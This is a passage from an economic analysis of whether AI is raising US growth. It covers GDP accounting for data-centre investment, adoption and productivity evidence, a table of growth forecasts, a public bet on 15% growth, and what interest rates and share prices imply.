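If a company spends $10 billion on an American data centre, including $5 billion on imported chips, investment rises by $10 billion and imports by $5 billion, so GDP rises by $5 billion. Statisticians subtract the chips because the investment figure includes them even though they were made abroad, so importing them doesn't reduce the country's production.

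Soto and colleagues estimate that investment in software, data centres, power facilities and computer equipment contributed meaningfully to American growth from 2025 to the first quarter of 2026. The net effect varied a lot between quarters, because a surge in imports could offset much of the investment's contribution. These figures are estimates because the national accounts have no separate line for AI.

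Investment adds to growth only when it rises. The four largest technology companies plan to spend about $740 billion in 2026, about $330 billion more than in 2025. In an economy of about $32 trillion, that increase would add one percentage point to growth if they spent all of it in the United States on American goods. If half went on imports and foreign sites, it would add half a point. To add as much in 2027, they would have to raise their spending by another $330 billion. Spending $740 billion again would add nothing to growth, even though twice as many new data centres would be in use.

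### Adoption without much extra productivity

*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), finds that consumers and firms are rapidly taking up AI, although most firms use it very little or not at all. AI developers have grown quickly and now account for a noticeable fraction of the software industry's sales. Demand from data centres has pushed up the price of memory chips, and software prices have risen too, by enough to increase overall inflation.

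AI's effects on productivity and jobs appear small so far. American productivity growth has picked up in recent years, but Carollo and colleagues think most of the change began before generative AI spread. AI may be affecting some young workers and a few narrow occupations. Carollo and colleagues expect large effects eventually. They did most of their analysis in June 2026, so it doesn't cover the rapid growth in AI revenue that summer.

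Surveys also suggest that AI use is wide but shallow. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 18% of American firms used AI at the end of 2025, while about 41% of workers said in November that they used generative AI for work. The gap is partly due to the many small firms, which use AI less. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) found in a survey of executives that firms thought AI had raised their productivity by more than their own figures showed. The gains seemed to come mainly from new products and higher demand, which estimates based on cost savings on individual tasks leave out.

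Soto and colleagues also found that productivity has grown faster in finance, information and professional services, where AI can do more of the work, than in sectors such as construction. But it was already growing faster there before generative AI, and the trends haven't clearly changed since.

More recent figures show a strong economy but no jump in productivity. American GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, or about 1.1% over the three months, according to Axios's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026). The government had revised its estimate upwards because of investment in AI and higher consumer spending. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) reports that output per hour rose 2.1% from a year before, at the low end of the range of year-on-year growth over the past two years. The entrepreneur Messer argues in *AI is everywhere except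 in the GDP numbers* (2026) that growth would look even weaker without data centre construction.

Workers' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, and 2026 is on track to be the first year below half since records began in 1929, as International Business Times reports in *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). Replacing workers with machines would be expected to lower this share, but AI developers can't be the main direct cause, because their sales are too small compared with the economy and the largest of them still make losses. Other firms might be using AI to hold down their wage bills, though the staff paper found little sign of that by June. The share had also been drifting down for decades before ChatGPT.

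### What GDP misses

GDP leaves out most of the benefit of free services. If a billion people used free chatbots and each would have paid $10 a month for them, the benefit would be $120 billion a year, about 0.1% of world output. GDP would include little more than the advertising. It may fall when someone asks a chatbot a legal question instead of paying a lawyer. But this omission is too small to hide explosive growth. Even if each person valued the service at $100 a month, and all of that value had appeared since 2022, counting it would have raised world growth by only about a quarter of a percentage point a year.

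Price cuts and improvements in quality are harder to measure. Suppose a law firm uses AI to draft the same number of contracts and cuts its prices by 40%. If statisticians miss the price cut, they will record a 40% fall in the firm's output, although its clients received just as much. Similarly, if a software company adds an AI assistant and raises its price by 10%, statisticians may record some of the rise as inflation even though customers are getting a better product.

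Soto and colleagues point out that the benefits of AI can also be recorded under the wrong industry. If a bank uses AI to approve loans more cheaply, the gain is counted under banking, not AI. Statistics also largely leave out the time firms spend learning to use AI, which makes productivity look worse at first, as in the J-curve.

### What would change first

Soto and colleagues expect AI to become more capable and cheaper first, then firms to invest in it and adopt it, and only later productivity and employment to change across the economy. The first two stages are well under way. For the third, they suggest watching for a widening productivity lead in the sectors most exposed to AI and a lasting change in the hiring of exposed workers. Employers tend to hire fewer young people before they dismiss anyone, so job openings may fall before unemployment rises.

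Prices could help show which kind of growth is coming. If unautomated tasks hold the economy back, AI services will keep getting cheaper while the pay of electricians and nurses rises. If machines begin to build more machines with little human help, memory chips, power equipment and robots should become cheaper even as factories make many more of them. So far memory has become more expensive, which suggests demand is growing faster than factories can expand.

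## Forecasts, bets and market prices

Well-informed people expect anything from about 2% growth a year to several doublings of the economy within a decade. Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) describes published forecasts collected by the economist Tom Cunningham. Almost all the economists in the collection expect AI to add less than 3 percentage points to annual growth. People at or close to AI companies expect much more, in some cases growth of 30% a year.

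### The range of forecasts

The highest figures in the table below come mostly from people who work or have worked at AI companies. Moll and Imas quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic; Sholto Douglas, a researcher there; and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who wrote the essay *Situational Awareness*. EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026) reports the view of Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic.

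Economists supplied most of the low figures. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists and four other groups for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, which also cites estimates from the Penn Wharton Budget Model and the OECD. Sytsma (2025) ran simulations for the research organisation RAND in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*. Harford's *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?* (2025) reports the investment firm ARK's figure. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) reports the economist Gad Levanon's figure, and 24/7 Wall St.'s *Elon Musk calls for GDP growth above 3.3% next year* (2026) reports Musk's.

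| Forecaster | Date | Growth per year | Period | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 2025 | Under 0.1 points extra | Ten years | AI saves as much labour as in early trials |
| Penn Wharton | 2025 | About 0.15 points extra | To 2035 | None |
| OECD | 2025 | 0.4–1.3 points extra, per worker | Ten years | Countries where AI can do a lot of the work |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | Sept 2026 | Under 0.5 points extra | By 2030 | AI does 4% of tasks |
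| Karger and colleagues, all groups | March 2026 | 2.5% | By 2030 | None |
| Karger and colleagues, economists only | March 2026 | 3.5% | By 2050 | Rapid AI progress by 2030 |
| Musk | Sept 2026 | Over 3.3% | 2027 | None |
| Levanon | Nov 2026 | 3–4% | To 2031 | No recession |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | Sept 2026 | Twice the normal rate | By 2030 | AI does 12% of tasks |
| Moll and Imas | Sept 2026 | 4–5% | 10–15 years | None |
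| Sytsma | Oct 2025 | 3.8 points extra | 2025–2045 | AI agents instead of tools only |
| ARK | By Oct 2025 | 7% | Not given | None |
| Clark | Oct 2026 | About 8% | To 2030 | Conditions like a singularity |
| Amodei | Feb 2026 | 10–15% | Not given | None |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | Sept 2026 | 15% | By 2030 | AI does almost a third of tasks |
| Douglas | Aug 2026 | Repeated doublings | 2030s | None |
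| Epoch AI | 2025 | Over 20% | Not given | AI automates 30% of tasks |
| Aschenbrenner | 2024 | 30% or more | Next decade | None |

Few of these are plain predictions. Amodei and Aschenbrenner wrote that growth could reach their figures, and Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to their scenarios. Moll and Imas call 4–5% a reasonable baseline but say they aren't making a forecast.

Some of the boldest-sounding forecasts also imply fairly ordinary numbers. Growing from about $32 trillion today to Clark's $44 trillion requires growth of 8% a year, or less if his figure includes inflation. Douglas advised people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s. Moll and Imas read this as growth of 100% a year, but two doublings in ten years would require only 15% a year.

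AI insiders have a reason to be optimistic, because high expectations help their companies raise money, but they also see new models months before anyone else. Their past forecasts have tended to be right about the direction but too early. In 2024 Aschenbrenner extrapolated that a large technology company would reach $100 billion of annualised AI revenue by mid-2026, and Anthropic had about half that in May. In March 2025 Amodei expected AI to be writing 90% of code within three to six months, which was too soon for the software industry as a whole. Musk, who endorsed Douglas's advice, expected a million driverless taxis in 2020. These forecasts were about technology and sales, whereas Musk's guess for 2027 will be one of the first from this group that anyone can check against GDP.

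### Anthropic's and RAND's scenarios

Korinek, an economist at Anthropic according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), wrote the scenarios for the company with colleagues. In the substantial scenario, AI can do half of all knowledge work by 2030, but firms don't yet use it for everything it can do, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026). In the extreme scenario, AI outperforms people at nearly every knowledge-work task, and Axios reports economy-wide unemployment of nearly 12%.

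The extreme scenario looks a lot like the weak-link models. Office workers' wages are 11.5% lower than they would have been without AI, while everyone else's are 34% higher, because the economy runs short of the work that AI can't do. The 32% rise in GDP is also within the range of one-time gains that Jones and Tonetti's formula gives for automating a third of the economy. Growth reaches 15% because that gain arrives in about four years, so the scenario is weak evidence that such growth could last.

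Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* describes its extreme scenario as likely driven by AI that improves itself, yet in its model faster discovery raises output per worker by well under 1%. Korinek and colleagues regard this estimate as a lower bound because they leave out some of the feedback between research and automation. They also find that the three scenarios hardly diverge before the end of 2027, so weak growth figures until then wouldn't rule out the extreme one.

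Sytsma compares an economy that uses AI only as a tool with one in which AI agents work alone and can copy themselves. The second grows 3.8 percentage points a year faster on average, but a few simulations with explosive growth raise that average, so the median gap of 2.6 points is a better guide to a typical run. By 2045 the economy with agents is 3.6 times as large as the other on average, whereas a steady gap of 2.6 points would make it about 1.7 times as large. Sytsma also assumes that people solve the safety problems of autonomous AI and that the transition has no large costs.

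### Surveys of economists and forecasters

Karger and colleagues surveyed academic economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, members of the public and superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions). The median respondent in every group expected growth of 2.5% a year, half a percentage point more than typical official and private forecasts.

On average, the economists gave a 61% chance of moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid case, AI outperforms every freelance programmer and paralegal, and robots can help in any home or factory, all as cheaply and reliably as people do today. Even then, the economists expected growth of only 3.5% a year. If that lasted from 2030 to 2050, the economy would end up about a third larger than at 2% a year. This seems low, because in models where machines replace labour, robots that do factory work as cheaply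 as people set off fast growth. The forecast makes sense only if adoption takes decades or something other than labour runs short.

Smith (2026), in *Roundup #88*, gives a figure of 5.3% for the survey's AI experts, so even their figure was far below Amodei's. Karger and colleagues found that most of the disagreement about growth was about what very capable AI would do to the economy, whereas Cunningham had argued that it was mainly about how fast AI will improve. If Karger and colleagues are right, better models won't settle the argument until their effects appear in economic output.

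Forecasts also depend on how researchers ask the question. The general public's median in this survey was 2.5%, like everyone else's. But Korinek and colleagues asked 10,980 American adults when AI would be able to do various tasks, how widely people would use it and how much time it would save. When they put the median answers into their model, GDP came out 8% higher by 2030, close to the substantial scenario. People apparently expect a lot from AI in each part of the economy but much less overall, or else the model overstates the combined effect of their answers.

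An earlier tournament tested whether argument could bring the two sides together. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 89 superforecasters and 80 AI experts for the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100. The median answer was 5% among superforecasters and 25% among AI experts. The participants then read one another's reasons, and could win rewards for predicting what the other group would say. Afterwards the AI experts' median was still 25%, and the superforecasters' had fallen to 2.5%. Asterisk describes a follow-up in which 22 people spent 20 to 80 hours each on their opponents' arguments, with no more success. According to the article, the arguments on both sides are weak, so people sensibly stay near their original estimates.

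The institute later checked the tournament's short-term questions about AI. On four tests, the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the results AI achieved, and the AI experts had given 24.6%. AI reached a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given that a 2.3% chance of happening by 2025, and the experts 8.6%. Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. This is a good reason to discount their views on how fast AI will improve, but a weaker reason to discount their views on economic growth, which also depends on how quickly hospitals and builders change.

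Karger and colleagues' respondents had answered by March 2026, before AI's success rate on freelance projects rose from about 4% to 16%. But opinion may not have changed much since. In October, EconoTimes reported that the same institute had found that roughly four in five people in every group expected little change in the world by the end of 2030.

### Five conditions for double-digit growth

Moll and Imas think, as the technologists do, that an explosion in AI's abilities is already happening. They also show that an ordinary Solow model with plausible numbers can produce explosive growth. But they object that growth above 10% within 10 to 15 years requires five things to happen together. Imas works at Google DeepMind, so employer loyalty can't easily explain his doubts.

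Rapid growth may not require AI to automate the whole economy. The best argument for this comes from Epoch AI, whose researchers were surprised to find that growth in their model could exceed 20% once AI had automated 30% of tasks, although growth above 30% required 50% to 70%. Korinek and colleagues also get 15% growth with AI doing almost a third of tasks and no progress in robotics. Automation would still have to be fast, and neither model shows that it will be, since both take the speed at which AI spreads or improves largely from their inputs.

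Fast growth also requires people to keep spending heavily on what machines produce. Moll and Imas list things that could draw their money elsewhere, including messy jobs, scarce materials and services that customers value because a person provides them. If automated industries grow by 20% a year and the rest by 1%, the economy grows by more than 10% only while automated industries receive at least 47% of spending. If automated industries grow by 30%, the required share is 31%. Technologists can therefore reply that double-digit growth is compatible with a large human sector. But falling prices tend to shrink the automated share unless people buy much more, as they might with travel or bigger houses.

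The third condition is that somebody buys the output and firms invest to produce it. Binder argued that the world could absorb more than ten times today's physical output before everyone lived like a wealthy American. Investment doesn't look like a problem yet either. Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026) shows the largest data centre companies planning to spend $500 billion more than in 2026. But the macroeconomists in that survey thought a collapse in AI spending would be the most likely cause of the next recession, so investment could stop well before the growth arrives.

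Moll and Imas also assume that growth would need to avoid being disrupted by AI-driven cyber incidents that destroy economic value. This seems the least demanding of the five assumptions. In an economy of machines growing by 30% a year, attacks that destroyed an extra 5% of the capital stock every year would cut growth to 25%. Defenders can also use AI. Cyberattacks could do more harm by slowing automation, if they made banks and power companies afraid to let AI agents run anything important.

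The final condition is that AI automates research and so makes technology advance explosively. Technologists can point to Davidson and colleagues' simulation, in which automated software research leads to a singularity within six years. They could also deny that this condition is necessary, since Korinek and colleagues get 15% growth with almost no help from research, at least for a short time. Research matters much more for growth that continues after the easily automated work is done.

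If the five conditions were independent and each had a 70% chance, all five would hold only 17% of the time. They aren't independent, because AI good enough to automate research would also help with robots and cyber defence. A brief boom may not need the fifth condition either. Moll and Imas make a good case that double-digit growth is unlikely by default, but "extremely unlikely" seems too strong.

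They suspect that technologists extrapolate from their own surroundings, where AI has already changed nearly everything. Economists may likewise extrapolate from the last 150 years. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, Tamay Besiroglu, who wrote the review of explosive growth with Erdil, argued that accelerations of this size are something of a historical norm, since they followed both the start of farming and the Industrial Revolution.

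### A bet on 15% growth

In August 2026 Moll made a public bet with the philosopher William MacAskill, and others joined both sides. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms. The fast-growth side wins if US real GDP per person in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15% above its previous peak, defined as the highest figure for any quarter up to a year earlier.

For example, if GDP per person peaked at $80,000 in the spring of 2031, it would have to reach $92,000 by the spring of 2032. If a recession cut it to $70,000 and it recovered to $85,000 within a year, the 21% rebound wouldn't count, because $85,000 is only about 6% above the old peak. The figures come from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, and only humans count as people, even if official statistics one day include AI systems. The fast-growth side wins as soon as a qualifying figure appears, but if the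 increase is between 14.5% and 15.5%, the bettors wait for the Bureau's third estimate.

The odds are four to one. MacAskill and two others originally staked $60,000 against $240,000 from Moll and Andrew Ho. The bettors adjust the amounts for inflation but have set no money aside, so only their reputations guarantee payment. Smith reports that the total had grown from $300,000 to $425,000 by 1 September. Imas had joined Moll's side, and his Google DeepMind colleague Samuel Albanie had raised his stake on MacAskill's side. In November EconoTimes described Moll's own stake as $80,000 against $20,000, with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now on MacAskill's side and the economist Robin Hanson on Moll's.

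At these odds, betting on fast growth has a positive expected payoff for anyone who thinks its chance is above 20%. But they would be paid only after the country had become much richer, when an extra dollar may matter less to them, so they probably need to think the chance is somewhat higher for the bet to be worthwhile. (MacAskill's winnings would go to a charity that works on AI safety or similar risks.) The bet doesn't show how far above or below 20% anyone's estimate is. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) describes the disagreement as genuine and sides with Moll.

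The bar is half the rate that counts as explosive. Even the extreme Anthropic scenario would narrowly miss it, because 15% GDP growth is only about 14.4% per person if the population grows by 0.5%. An older bet between Matthew Barnett and Ted Sanders uses the full threshold and a longer deadline. According to Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet*, Barnett wins if world output or world energy use exceeds its previous yearly peak by 30% before 2043. Energy use is a useful second test because statisticians could easily mismeasure the output of an economy full of new products but would be unlikely to miss a 30% jump in energy use.

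The blog's author, the economist Bryan Caplan, expects to lose an earlier bet with Barnett. In January 2023, Caplan bet that AI would not earn A grades on most of his economics exams by 2029. GPT-4 got an A about two months later. Here too, an economist underestimated AI's abilities, but no bet on how AI will affect growth has been settled yet.

### What interest rates would show

Investors have far more money at stake than these bettors. In *AGI and the EMH* (2023), Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argue that if investors expected either explosive growth or a catastrophe, long-term interest rates would be high. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have little reason to save now, and neither do people who expect to be dead. Lenders would therefore ask for more. Firms would also compete to borrow, because machines that reproduce themselves quickly earn enormous returns.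 A standard formula covers the savers' side:

real interest rate = impatience + yearly risk of catastrophe + s × growth of consumption per person

A real interest rate is one adjusted for inflation. s measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they become richer. It is 1 if a person with twice the income values an extra dollar half as much. If impatience is 1%, there is no risk of catastrophe and s is 1, the real rate is 3% when growth is 2% and 16% when growth is 15%. Chow and colleagues also found that real rates tended to be higher in countries where forecasters expected faster growth.

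When they wrote, 30-year inflation-protected US government bonds paid about 1.5% a year, and in 2025 they paid about 2.5%. In early 2000, during the internet boom, they paid more than 4%, though such bonds were new then and harder to sell. These rates are far too low for investors who are sure of explosive growth, but they are compatible with a fair chance of it, as a calculation from the same theory shows. In that calculation, growth is 2% for seven years, and then either stays there or jumps to 15% for the remaining 23 years of a bond that makes a single payment at the end.

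| Chance of the jump to 15% growth | Rise in the bond's real yield |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.2 points |
| 20% | 0.7 points |
| 50% | 2.2 points |
| 80% | 4.8 points |
| 100% | 9.9 points |

If growth is fast, people become so rich that the bond's fixed payment is worth almost nothing to them; otherwise, it keeps its full value. A 20% chance of fast growth can therefore reduce the bond's price by at most 20%, which over 30 years adds only 0.7 percentage points to the yearly yield. The rise in yields of about one point between 2023 and 2025 would fit a roughly 25% chance of fast growth, but heavy government borrowing could explain it just as well. Bond yields are good evidence against a confident, widely shared expectation of explosive growth, but very poor evidence about the 20% in Moll's bet.

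There are other reasons to be careful about inferring expectations of AI from market prices. Workers who expect AI to take their jobs may save more, which pushes interest rates down. If most of the gains go to a few owners, ordinary savers won't expect to be rich. Investors can also be slow to react, as in February 2020, when American share prices reached a record high weeks after China had locked down Wuhan.

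Chow and colleagues reply that an investor who foresaw the boom could make a fortune before it arrived, because bond prices would fall as soon as other investors came to expect it too. If yields rose from 2.5% to 12.4%, the bond in the table would lose 94% of its value. But betting against bonds costs money every year, and an investor who is right but ten years early may run out of money.

### What share prices show

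Share prices look like a more direct measure, but they are harder to interpret. In the simplest theory, the price of a share depends on the gap between two rates:

price = next year's dividend / (return investors require − growth of dividends)

A share that will pay a $3 dividend next year is worth $100 if investors require a 7% return and expect dividends to grow 4% a year forever. If they come to expect 6% growth and still require 7%, it is worth $300. But if explosive growth raised the original required return and growth rate by ten points each, to 17% and 14%, the price would stay at $100. High share prices therefore fit moderately fast growth with low interest rates better than they fit explosive growth.

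At the end of September 2026, 24/7 Wall St. showed the S&P 500 index of large American companies at about 7,700, almost 90% higher than when OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to Econbrowser, technology companies make up between a third and a half of the index's value, depending on the definition. Investors expect large profits from AI, but they may expect some of those profits to be taken from other companies. A firm that takes its competitors' customers can become very valuable while the economy grows at its usual rate. Growth could also explode without benefiting shareholders much, if competition or taxes took most of the gains away from them.

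The prices might also be wrong. *Can AI Productivity Grow Fast Enough to Justify Big Tech's Spending?* (Knowledge at Wharton, 2026), which features work by the finance professor Jessica Wachter, warns that the roughly $1 trillion investment in AI may require productivity to nearly triple. Part of the demand depends on AI companies financing one another. Econbrowser cites an estimate that the chip maker Nvidia alone accounts for about $700 billion of corporate commitments. If one large company could no longer pay, its suppliers' share prices would fall too, even if AI kept improving.
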